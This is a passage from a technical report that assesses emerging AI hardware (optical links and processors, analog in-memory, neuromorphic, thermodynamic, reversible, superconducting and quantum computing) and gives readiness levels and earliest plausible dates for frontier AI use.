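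A third product, the optical circuit switch, steers beams from one fibre to another, often with tiny mirrors, and never converts the light into electrical signals. These switches change connections too slowly to direct individual packets of data, but they can rearrange a whole cluster between jobs or route around a failed machine. Google has used them for years to connect its TPUs. Demand for them helped the laser maker Lumentum more than double its quarterly revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

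Supply is now the main limit on all these products. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make the lasers from indium phosphide. In July 2026, Lumentum's chief executive said the supply of this material and of the factories that process it was about 30% below what customers need (James, 2026, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*). Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its rival Coherent, but new capacity takes time. The Dutch company SMART Photonics expects the first customer batches from a new factory in 2028 (Mereu, 2026, *AI is photonics' killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?*). Co-packaged optics also need the advanced packaging lines used to make AI processors, so TrendForce expects the two to compete for capacity.

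Yield and repair are also problems. *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported fears in June that inconsistent yields would cause more delay. A technician can swap a failed pluggable module in minutes, but a failed optical engine may mean replacing the whole switch. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) therefore lists ease of repair as one of the conditions for wide use.

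Pluggable modules are at TRL 9 and MRL 10. Co-packaged switches are at about TRL 9, because Lambda runs real work on them. But they are only at MRL 8 or 9, because shipments are small and yields are unsettled. Lumentum expects demand for its co-packaged laser chips to take off in the second half of 2027, with leading customers deploying at scale in 2028, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会* ("Lumentum earnings call"). TrendForce independently expects volumes to rise in 2027–28.

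Co-packaged optics will have a modest effect on power use. In the Epoch AI breakdown from the last section, switches and other equipment outside the servers use about 12% of the electricity that a site spends on computing. Even if optical modules used all of that, a 70% cut, the most that TrendForce reports for Broadcom's switch, would save only about 8% of the site's computing electricity. The larger benefit is that operators can connect more GPUs with the same power and with fewer parts that can fail.

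### How light multiplies a matrix

The classic optical processor uses interference. An interferometer splits a beam between two paths and delays the light in one of them slightly. When the paths rejoin, the waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay. An interferometer with two inputs, a and b, produces two outputs:

a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ

The delay sets the angle θ. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and an angle of 30 degrees, the outputs are 0.62 and 0.93. This multiplies the inputs by a two-by-two matrix, but the matrix can only rotate a vector without changing its length.

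Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. Engineers therefore build one mesh of interferometers for each rotation and put a row of attenuators or amplifiers between them. This takes about N² components for an N-by-N matrix, or 4,096 for N = 64. All N² multiplications happen as the light passes through, and the electronics only supply N inputs and read N outputs. The hoped-for savings come from this difference, since doubling N quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the number of inputs and outputs.

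Each component in an optical processor absorbs some light. If each interferometer loses 0.1 decibels, the laser has to be about 4.4 times as strong to compensate in a mesh 64 interferometers deep, and about 360 times as strong in one 256 deep. Many newer designs avoid deep meshes and send each beam through only one or a few modulators before a detector adds up the results.

### What optical processors have done so far

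Lightmatter, an American company, and Lightelligence each published a working processor in *Nature* in April 2025. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightelligence's processor, PACE. Later that year, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) described a different machine, which Microsoft researchers built from small LEDs, a light modulator like those in projectors, and analog electronics. The table also includes *PACE 2*, a card Lightelligence released in 2025, and a processor from the start-up Opticore, which Hamerly presented in *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026).

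| Machine | Matrix size | Precision | Demonstrated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit numbers that share exponents | Image recognition, the language model BERT, Atari games |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits on average, with one-bit inputs | Optimisation problems |
| Microsoft's analog optical computer | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | Images of digits and clothes, curve fitting, optimisation |
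| PACE 2 | 128 × 128 | 8-bit outputs | Sold as a programmable accelerator card |
| Opticore processor | 256 × 256 | Up to 7 bits | Matrix multiplication |

PACE is fast because its task lets light circulate through the same matrix until the answer settles, with each pass taking about 3 nanoseconds. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE was 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems on one optimisation task. A language model is less suited to PACE because it needs inputs with more than one bit and passes data through many different matrices.

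Lightmatter's result is more relevant to AI. *A New Kind of Computer* (Lightmatter, 2025) reports that the company's processor ran standard networks without retraining and came close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital chips. Each block of numbers shares an exponent, so the analog circuits handle only small integers. For example, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by Lightelligence staff, reports that Lightmatter's processor reached 97.8% of the digital accuracy on a set of small images.

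The optical processor's energy use is less impressive, with an efficiency roughly level with that of the H100, a GPU from 2022. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That speed matches one multiply-and-add a billion times a second for each of the 65,536 weights in four 128-by-128 matrices. GPU makers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, and on that basis the processor does about 1.6 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion at its full 700 watts, which also covers its memory. The optical processor is about an eighth as fast as the H100, although its four optical cores take up about 14 square centimetres, compared with 8 for the H100. Dumé reports that the team thinks one core could grow to 512 by 512, which would do 16 times the arithmetic with four times the inputs and outputs.

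Lightmatter presents this processor as research, "a look-ahead at what may come tomorrow", and describes connecting millions of chips as today's problem. *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed production hardware for optical links in 2025. Lightmatter has therefore chosen to sell links first, even though it built one of the best optical processors.

Kalinin and colleagues project a far larger gain for Microsoft's machine, about 500 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with up to 4.5 trillion for a GPU. The machine they built is tiny, with 16 light sources and 256 weights, though it can run 16 such networks in turn, for 4,096 weights in total. An answer settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the electronics sample it for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long, to reduce noise. The researchers envisage using 50 to 1,000 modules for models of 0.1 to 2 billion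 weights. At that rate, GLM-5.2, the open model from the last section, would need about 375,000 modules for its roughly 750 billion weights. The machine runs equilibrium models, which apply the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing, so frontier labs would have to adopt that design to benefit.

Other machines are moving out of the optics laboratory. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was fitted into a standard server rack and controlled from PyTorch, though it has only nine inputs and three outputs. The website Live in the Future reports that the German company Q.ANT has installed its second-generation processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. The centre is a realistic setting, but a trial there does not show that the processors could compete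 for a frontier lab's work.

### How currents multiply a matrix

An analog in-memory chip uses Ohm's law to multiply in each memory cell and Kirchhoff's current law to add up the currents in each column. Suppose a column has two cells that store the weights 3 and 1 as conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, and the inputs 2 and 1 arrive as 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The cells pass 6 and 1 microamps, so the column wire carries 7 microamps, which matches the correct answer of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. For negative weights, designers use a second column and subtract its current.

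IBM researchers have built some of the strongest chips of this kind. One reported in 2023 has 35 million cells of phase-change memory, the type of memory that Optane used. It performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, nearly three times the GPU figure that Kalinin and colleagues use. The team spread a speech recogniser with 45 million weights over five chips. They later ran ALBERT, a small transformer, which is the type of network behind today's language models. ALBERT has about 7 million distinct weights, and it lost about two percentage points of accuracy on the hardware. But at the speech recogniser's 9 million weights per chip, GLM-5.2 would fill about 83,000 chips.

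Some chips sold for "in-memory computing" are digital. The start-up d-Matrix, for example, sells data-centre chips that do digital arithmetic inside the memory. They keep part of the benefit of analog in-memory computing by moving less data, and they avoid the problems of analog signals. The analog chips on sale are mostly for small devices, where the demands on accuracy and size are lower.

### The obstacles they share

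Optical and analog processors have to convert digital inputs to analog signals and convert the results back. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the energy of one conversion at b bits as a constant times 2^b, so each extra bit doubles it. With a constant of 50 femtojoules, an 8-bit conversion takes 12.8 picojoules. If a column adds up 64 products before the conversion, that is 0.2 picojoules per product. An H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules in total per multiply-and-add. At 12 bits, the conversion alone takes 3.2 picojoules per product, more than twice the H100's total.

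The usual way to reduce conversion energy per product is to use larger arrays, which spread each conversion over more products. But longer columns need more precise conversions, which offsets some or all of the saving. Doubling a column's length doubles its largest possible total, so keeping the same absolute accuracy takes one more bit, which doubles the energy of each conversion and cancels the saving. In practice, positive and negative products partly cancel, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the column's length, and half a bit is enough. Doubling the column then cuts the conversion energy per product by about 30% instead of 50%.

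Zhu and colleagues simulated complete optical systems with converters, lasers and memory, all at 8 bits and 5 gigahertz. Conversion and modulation consistently used more energy than the lasers or data movement. Two established designs, one based on interferometer meshes and the other on tiny ring-shaped filters, had high overheads. A third design, which loads both sets of numbers through fast modulators, used less energy than Nvidia's B200 for the same work. This is the best whole-system evidence for optical processors, but it comes from a simulation, and several of the reviewers had designed the third system.

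A more radical option is to convert less often. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, note that neural networks apply a nonlinear step after each matrix multiplication, and that no good optical device for it exists. Most optical processors therefore return to electronics after every layer. Microsoft's machine does the nonlinear step with analog electronics and converts only after about nine rounds.

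**Precision.** AI's move to shorter numbers helps analog chips more than digital ones. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy of converting between analog and digital signals 16-fold, while a digital multiplier shrinks only about fourfold. However, the totals still need more bits than the inputs, and noise and drift add errors that vary from chip to chip. *Hardware Acceleration of Stochastic Neural Networks Enabled by Bit‐Cell Level Co‐Design* describes how to avoid needing exact analog levels by using magnetic memory to represent a value as the average of a long stream of random bits. The error in this average falls only with the square root of the stream's length, so each extra bit of precision requires a stream four times as long.

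**Memory.** No optical device stores data as densely or for as long as an electronic memory cell. Rod Tucker, an engineer at the University of Melbourne, made this point in *Photonic Processors Light the Way* (Communications of the ACM), and Lightmatter calls a scalable replacement for DRAM an unresolved challenge. An optical processor therefore loads its weights from the same memory stacks as a GPU. It could speed up training and the reading of prompts, but not the writing of replies, which is limited by memory. Analog in-memory chips avoid loading weights because the weights stay in place, but they would still need fast ordinary memory for the record of each conversation.

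**Attention.** An interferometer mesh handles attention badly because both of the matrices it multiplies change with the user's text. Zhu and colleagues report that a processor needs about 1.5 milliseconds to work out the settings for a 12-by-12 matrix. At 5 gigahertz, the optical part could have multiplied by that matrix 7.5 million times in that time. Newer designs solve this by loading both matrices at full speed, as Opticore's processor does, or by setting the weights electrically, as Lightmatter's does. Both approaches require more conversions. Designers of in-memory chips usually leave attention to digital circuits, as in the analog server discussed earlier. If those circuits use a quarter of the chip's energy, even analog arrays that used no energy would make the chip only four times as efficient.

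Many optical processors also draw power when idle, because small heaters hold their components at the right settings. Zhou and Dong suggest phase-change materials, which keep their state without power, but these wear out with repeated rewriting.

### Readiness and earliest dates

Optical processors are at about TRL 5 for small models, since Lightmatter's processor ran several complete networks in server hardware. For frontier inference they are closer to TRL 4, because nobody has shown one running a model of realistic size with its memory attached. Microsoft's machine is at TRL 4, and an analog in-memory server is at TRL 3, as in the earlier worked example.

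Developers have given few dates. Lightmatter and Microsoft offer none for a processor that could compete with GPUs, and Lightelligence already sells its card but does not aim it at frontier models. GESDA's *Optical Computing* gives the clearest independent estimate for optics, a five-year forecast of processors that run all kinds of AI models. GESDA bases its optimism partly on two start-ups whose new processors, it says, suggest that the technology is "on the cusp of commercial breakout". One of them is almost certainly Lightmatter, whose own priority is optical links rather than processors, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Tucker doubted that a general-purpose photonic computer would arrive soon but accepted that analog optics could have a role in neural networks. For analog in-memory servers, the closest to an independent estimate is the undated IRDS view that new devices will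 enter use as accelerators for one kind of calculation.

The dates below are this report's judgments of the earliest plausible year, not the most likely one. They assume that development goes well and that a large buyer commits early.

| Technology | Component use | Inference use | Training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | Already reached; co-packaged links in volume in 2027–28 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
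| Optical processors | 2031 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Analog in-memory chips | 2034 | 2036 | 2040s |

The estimate for optical processors counts Gargini's five years of development from now, because the research stage is nearly complete and both 2025 teams made their chips with standard CMOS processes. A first product in 2031 might serve as a coprocessor for reading prompts. Building enough of them to run a tenth of a frontier lab's inference would take perhaps two more years, and training would need a later generation with better precision. Analog in-memory chips are about three years behind, because someone must first build a complete server and run a large model on it. The date for training on analog chips is much later because training would also need a memory cell that survives constant rewriting.

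GPU progress could push all of these dates back. If GPUs keep doubling their 16-bit efficiency every 1.57 years, the best GPU of 2031 will be about 50 times as efficient as the H100. Lightmatter's 2025 processor only matches the H100, so its successors would have to improve about 50-fold in six years to match that GPU.

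## How close are neuromorphic, thermodynamic, reversible, superconducting and quantum machines?

Optical and analog processors are designed to do a GPU's multiplications more efficiently. Reversible and superconducting logic would also run today's models, but on unfamiliar circuits. Neuromorphic, thermodynamic and quantum machines work best on calculations that today's language models hardly use, so they need new algorithms as well as new hardware. As in the last section, each date is a judgment of the earliest plausible year.

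### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each holding some artificial neurons and the weights of their connections. A typical neuron adds up its inputs over time, while the total slowly leaks away, and sends a spike when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its total from one step to the next, receives an input of 0.4 at each step and has a threshold of 1. Its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so it fires on the third step and resets to zero. Silent neurons create no work for the rest of the network, so if 5% of the neurons fire, the chip reads only about 5% of the weights.

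The largest neuromorphic machine is in Dresden. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) reports that it has 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips and more than five million processor cores. It should simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to the NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025). Intel's Hala Point emulates up to 1.15 billion.

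Sparxity, which sells SpiNNaker2, was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has installed 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which works out to 4,320 chips. Sparxity says it has built 70,000 chips and has 30 customers (Peddie, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, 2026). By the throughput figures in Katti and colleagues, those 70,000 chips have the combined peak speed of about 81 H100s. A tenth of OpenAI's inference at the end of 2025 needed about 87,000 H100s.

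The peak efficiency of neuromorphic chips is also unremarkable. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2 and 5.65 trillion for the H100 GPU. Any large gain therefore has to come from skipping computations on zeros, but most of the numbers inside a standard language model are not zero.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model designed for the chip. Each of its 370 million weights is either zero or plus or minus a fixed number, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. The model also replaces attention with a recurrent unit, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing record of every token.

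| Writing text for one user | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 0.4 |
| Conventional models of similar size on a Jetson, Nvidia's small GPU for devices | 13–15 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Conventional model of the same size on an H100 | 21–23 | 5.5–8.2 |

The comparison with the H100 is misleading because serving one user leaves an H100 almost idle. If it served 14 conversations at once at the same power, its energy per token would fall to about Loihi 2's level, and operators usually serve far more than 14. On long prompts, which keep it busier, the H100 ran the same 370-million-weight model on 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates from a preliminary implementation that put one block of the model on one chip.

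The model also performs worse than its rivals. It averaged about 40% on six language tests, while a conventional Qwen model with 35% more weights scored 51%, though Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the Qwen model's better training. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that similar work on Loihi 2 used up to 10 times less energy and achieved four times the throughput, but this comparison was also with small GPUs for devices.

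Connecting a neuromorphic chip to an ordinary computer can use more energy than the chip saves. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) ran a small network on a single SpiNNaker2 chip. The chip was faster and more efficient than CPUs and a GPU during the calculation, but loading and unloading it took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the same step on the other machines.

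Spiking models don't need spiking chips. SpikingBrain, a family of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, includes one with 76 billion weights, 12 billion of which are active for each token. The family's largest speed tests ran on data-centre GPUs, according to *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026). If sparse models succeed, part of the benefit may be available on GPUs.

Some of the strongest results from brain-inspired hardware come from IBM's NorthPole, a chip that does not use spikes. It keeps all its weights beside its arithmetic units and computes with ordinary low-precision numbers. Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* reports that NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient as a comparable GPU on an image-recognition network. IBM said in 2024 that 16 NorthPole cards had run a language model with 3 billion weights at under a millisecond per token.

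Digital neuromorphic systems are at about TRL 7 or 8 as research instruments. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has installed one to explore possible uses (Sandia, 2025). These systems are at TRL 4 for frontier inference, because the evidence is a small language model running partly on laboratory hardware.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, according to Peddie's *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (2026). That would mean a result between 2036 and 2041. Sparxity is moving into AI inference now. Independent estimates depend on the milestone. Peddie thinks no neuromorphic chip runs models like GPT or Llama efficiently today, and that none will displace Nvidia before 2028. GESDA expects spiking hardware to reach commercial scale within five years and developers to increasingly adapt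 deep-learning models to it within ten. It doesn't expect AI in general to have moved to neuromorphic technology until the 25-year mark.

Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic and other analog-digital hybrids to have a large economic impact in 10 to 20 years, with energy efficiency 10 to 100 times that of a 28-nanometre CMOS process as of 2020. That process is several generations behind the H100's. Ordinary chips would become 100 times more efficient in about ten years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, the historical rate Katti and colleagues cite. They think this trend is flattening because CMOS has a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. An H100 uses about 700 per 16-bit operation, so that floor would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement. Their forecast is much stronger if the floor holds. Even so, they think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to work beside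 Nvidia's GPUs in data-centre racks soon, partly because the chips can't yet process many requests together.

Digital neuromorphic chips use ordinary CMOS, so manufacturing would not delay them much. Frontier AI could plausibly use them for inference in 2033 at the earliest, if a frontier lab adopts sparse or recurrent models by the end of the decade. Use in training is unlikely before 2040, since most can only run models trained elsewhere.

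### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, flips between 0 and 1 by itself because of the electrical noise in its transistors. Its input x sets the odds:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A p-bit with an input of 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while an input of 2 makes it a 1 about 88% of the time. In a network of p-bits, each one's input is a weighted sum of its neighbours' states. The network's pattern of 0s and 1s keeps changing at random, but some patterns appear much more often than others. Training adjusts the weights until the common patterns resemble the data, such as pictures of shoes.

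Normal Computing, an American start-up, uses a different circuit in which voltages fluctuate continuously. The connection strengths encode a matrix, and the way the voltages vary together gives its inverse. The answer is a statistical estimate, so reducing the error to about 1% takes around 10,000 independent readings, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about a million.

The published results mix measurements with simulations.

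| Company | Measured on hardware | Simulated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Extropic | Small p-bit circuits on its X0 test chip (2025) | About 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for generating small images of clothes; a chip called Z1 with about 250,000 p-bits |
| Normal Computing | Random sampling and the inversion of eight-by-eight matrices, on a circuit board with eight cells | Larger chips for generating images and video |
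| Unconventional AI | Nothing when it announced its funding in December 2025 | Hardware about as energy-efficient as biology |

Extropic's 10,000-fold figure compares a simulated chip with a real GPU on images of 28 by 28 pixels. GPUs are inefficient at such small tasks, and nobody knows whether p-bits could learn data as complicated as text. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in its first funding round. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had already sold an AI chip company to Intel, so the investment reflects investors' confidence in the team more than evidence about the hardware.

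Language models are a poor match for thermodynamic chips. A model with 100 billion active weights does about 200 billion operations to produce one token, then makes a single random choice among the candidates. Eliminating the work of making that choice would save almost nothing. Image generators seem more promising because they start from noise and refine it over many steps, but each step in today's systems runs a large neural network, which is mostly matrix multiplication. Extropic redesigns the model so that each step is simple enough for p-bits to sample directly.

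Thermodynamic chips are at about TRL 4 for their own small tasks. For frontier inference they are at TRL 2 or 3, because using them to generate useful text or large images has only been proposed and simulated. Normal Computing finished designing its first chip, CN101, in August 2025 and planned successors for 2026 and for late 2027 or early 2028. Independent forecasts are scarce. Katti and colleagues leave thermodynamic computing off their list of six hardware classes that matter for the future, and GESDA expects noisy optical chips to become the standard choice for probabilistic networks.

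Both start-ups use standard silicon, so a commercial chip for image generation could appear around 2030. Such chips could plausibly handle a tenth of a frontier lab's inference by 2036 at the earliest, and only if the lab changed the kind of model it serves. They would not be used for training until the 2040s, if at all.

### Reversible logic

An ordinary logic gate charges the next gate abruptly and wastes half of CV², the energy it draws from the supply. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time T, the loss is about

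(RC / T) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path and C the capacitance. With an RC of 1 picosecond and a ramp of 100 picoseconds, the loss falls from 50% of CV² to 1%. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns most of the stored energy to the supply. This works only if the circuit still knows what it stored. An AND gate with an output of 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs, so a reversible design keeps the inputs, copies the final answer and then runs the intermediate steps backwards.

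The hard part of reversible computing has been the power supply, which has to recover energy from the circuits and send it out again billions of times a second. Vaire Computing, a British and American start-up, built a resonator to do this on the same chip as its logic. In 2025, circuits on its 22-nanometre test chip, Ice River, used roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times less energy than conventional equivalents, but they were simple, such as a chain that passes bits along. These results put the technology at TRL 3 or 4, since the critical function works in a laboratory but nobody has shown a complete processor that saves energy.

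Vaire planned an AI inference processor for 2027 and said a 4,000-fold efficiency gain was 10 to 15 years away. The 4,000-fold figure comes from researchers with a stake in the field, and no independent group has published a date for AI use. GPU makers can also get a 1.8-fold gain by conventional means in about 16 months at the recent pace.

Slower switching would make replies from a reversible chip more expensive. In Matsuoka's model of inference costs, electricity makes up only about 5% of the hourly cost of a GB300, so a reversible chip with the same price, a tenth of the power draw and half the speed would nearly double the cost of each reply. But a data centre that has run out of power could serve five times as many replies with such chips, counting only the processors' power use. Reversible logic could also help chip-makers stack many layers of transistors, since heat is one of the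 main limits on stacking.

If Vaire's processor works and power stays scarce, reversible chips could plausibly be used for inference by 2033. Training could follow by 2036, which is sooner than for most alternatives because a reversible chip computes exactly the same digital answers as a GPU.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting computers use Josephson junctions as switches, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through a junction exceeds a critical value, the junction releases a tiny voltage pulse that lasts a picosecond or two. A circuit reads a pulse as 1 and no pulse as 0. With a critical current of 100 microamps, a pulse takes about 2 × 10^-19 joules, roughly 1/250 as much as the illustrative CMOS switch from the roadmap section.

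Cooling cancels most of that saving. Common designs operate at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The laws of thermodynamics require at least 70 watts at room temperature to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, and large refrigerators need several times that. The stronger argument for superconducting machines is that their wires carry pulses with almost no loss, whereas much of the energy in a CMOS chip goes into charging its wiring.

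The largest complete superconducting processors have far fewer components than a GPU. MANA, which researchers at Yokohama National University presented in 2020, has about 20,000 Josephson junctions, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. MANA handles 4-bit numbers and runs at 2.5 gigahertz. Some superconducting test circuits with simple repeating patterns have several hundred thousand junctions.

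Imec has replaced the niobium usually used in superconducting circuits with a related compound that withstands the heat of standard chip production. It has made narrow wires, junctions and capacitors on the same kinds of machine that make CMOS chips. In 2024 its researchers used results from separate test parts to project that a shoebox-sized stack could do about 20 billion billion 16-bit operations per second, about as many as 20,000 H100s, on about 500 kilowatts including cooling. That would be nearly 30 times as many operations per watt as an H100 at its rated power.

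Memory is the hardest problem for superconducting computers. They usually store a bit by trapping a quantum of magnetic flux in a superconducting loop. At 100 microamps, the loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which takes tens of micrometres of ordinary superconducting wire, whereas a modern CMOS memory cell is about 0.15 micrometres across. Imec's design therefore keeps the main memory in conventional DRAM at a warmer 77 kelvin, so it still has to move data between memory and processor, which also limits GPUs when they generate text.

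Superconducting logic is at about TRL 4 for small processors and TRL 3 for frontier AI. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, said in 2025 that it aimed to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. It claimed 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips, even after accounting for the energy used in cooling. Snowcap and imec are both developing the technology, so neither is an independent source, and Katti and colleagues do not include superconducting logic in their outlook. Gargini's rule would put a first product in the mid-2030s, because imec's new materials are still some years from the end of the research stage. Inference use is plausible from 2038. Training use is plausible soon after, from about 2040, because refrigeration favours large central machines, which training already needs.

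### Quantum computers

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and n qubits can be in a combination of 2^n patterns of 0s and 1s. Measuring the qubits gives only one pattern, so a quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed model of when quantum computing could help AI. The model first projects the number of qubits by extrapolating the growth of superconducting machines, the most common type. It follows the 90th percentile instead of the record holders because makers can build more qubits by accepting worse ones.

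Those physical qubits make errors in 0.1% to 1% of operations. Error correction combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. The number required is about

(4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1)²

Here p is the error rate of an operation on two physical qubits, p_th is the 1% threshold above which error correction fails, and p_L is the target error rate of one in 10^18 operations. When p is 0.5%, one logical qubit requires about 47,000 physical qubits. This falls to about 4,000 at 0.1% and about 900 at 0.01%.

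Better qubits also make the computer faster, because each logical operation needs fewer rounds of error checking and the machine can run more operations at once. In the model, speed rises with the 1.5th power of the factor by which the number of qubits needed falls. Cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the machine about nine times as fast.

For the algorithms in the study, each additional logical qubit doubles the size of the problem the machine can hold. Fifty logical qubits, or about 200,000 physical ones at an error rate of 0.1%, can index 10^15 items. Speed therefore soon replaces the number of qubits as the limit.

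Gundlach and colleagues compare how many operations a dollar buys in one second. A superconducting quantum computer runs at about 2 million steps per second, and error correction slows it a hundredfold. After allowing for the price and for operations on several qubits in parallel, a dollar buys roughly 10^5 logical operations. A dollar also rents more than a thousand H100s for one second, and they perform about 10^18 operations. For the same money, the quantum computer is therefore 10^13 times slower per operation.

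A quantum algorithm has to make up for this by needing far fewer operations. Grover's algorithm searches x items in about √x steps, while an ordinary computer needs x. It breaks even when 10^13 × √x = x, or x = 10^26. The last condition is that no calculation may take more than a month.

| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size at today's slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the best of x options | x | √x | 10^26 options |
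| Multiplying two dense N-by-N matrices | N³ | N² | N = 10^13 |
| Grouping n similar data points | n | log n | About 5 × 10^14 points |

The largest search over training settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred options. They forecast that the break-even point for such a search would still be around 10^24.

Quantum computers are no closer to an advantage in matrix multiplication. At 10^5 operations per second, a quantum computer could multiply matrices about 500,000 on a side in a month, while a dollar's worth of GPUs would do that in about a tenth of a second. The quantum computer would be faster on matrices of 16,000, about the size in Meta's Llama 3 405B, only if its slowdown fell about 600-million-fold. Attention has the same problem. For a text of a million tokens in which each token attends to only 100 others, the best quantum method takes about a hundredth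 as many steps as a classical one, which is far too small a saving to offset a 10^13-fold slowdown.

The matrix comparison uses the ordinary classical method, which takes about N³ steps. Gundlach and colleagues note that many classical methods with fewer steps are only of theoretical interest. Strassen's method is more practical and takes about N^2.8 steps, but it adds significant overhead. Any faster classical method would narrow the quantum computer's theoretical lead.

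Grouping data looks much better, and AI developers already group similar documents to remove duplicates from training data. Language-model datasets contain around 10^13 tokens and may more than double each year. However, the quantum algorithm works only if the data fall into clear clusters, and it needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), which lets a quantum computer look up many stored items in one step. Nobody has built a practical QRAM. Error correction would remove most of its speed, and without correction, errors may limit it to about 10^12 items. At that size, the quantum computer's slowdown would have to shrink about 360-fold for it to break even with a classical computer.

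Other quantum algorithms could speed up training exponentially, but only under strict conditions. The best-known one, HHL, solves systems of linear equations. It needs a matrix that is mostly zeros and well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the input don't greatly change the solution, and the computer must be able to load the input quickly. HHL's output is a quantum state that encodes the solution, and reading out all n numbers takes about n steps, which cancels the exponential gain. Researchers have since found ordinary algorithms that nearly match some of the quantum ones.

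Gundlach and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will not have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. In their sensitivity tests, the first year of advantage for dense matrix multiplication almost always falls after 2050. Faster growth in qubit counts hardly changes the dates, but faster gates could. Trapped-ion machines make fewer errors, but their gates are about a thousand times slower. Neutral-atom machines cost about a tenth as much per second but run about ten times slower, so a computation costs about the same.

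The model has several acknowledged weaknesses. It extrapolates mainly from superconducting machines and ignores the constant factors in each algorithm, though these would have to be enormous to change most of the results. It also covers only algorithms with a known number of steps, which leaves out quantum neural networks. Researchers have to test those by experiment, and benchmarks so far have found little or no advantage. Working quantum machines might speed up the discovery of algorithms, as working machines did in classical computing. GPU progress could also stall in the 2030s, which would make quantum machines more competitive, and photonic quantum computers might run faster.

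People who expect earlier use point to the hardware. In 2024 Google demonstrated on its Willow chip that logical errors roughly halve each time the error-correcting code grows by one step. This long-awaited result showed that error correction works, but at that rate one logical qubit of the quality assumed in the model would take about 20,000 physical qubits. IBM's roadmap scheduled Kookaburra, a chip that combines quantum memory with logic, for 2026, and the company expected outsiders to confirm a first practical advantage over classical computers by the end of that year. IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations for 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion operations for 2033.

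Even the 2033 machine would do only one ten-thousandth of the 10^13 operations that Grover's search needs to break even. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, said in 2025 that commercial applications would come within five years, but he meant areas such as materials and drugs. These forecasts don't conflict with the model, because a quantum computer that simulates molecules could supply training data for scientific AI models in the 2030s without running any part of a language model.

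Quantum computing is at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 for frontier AI, because its uses there exist only as algorithms on paper. Katti and colleagues expect error-corrected machines to bring large benefits only in the second half of the century, and only for narrow classes of problems. It is therefore implausible that quantum computers will train or run frontier models before 2050.

### What blocks each of them

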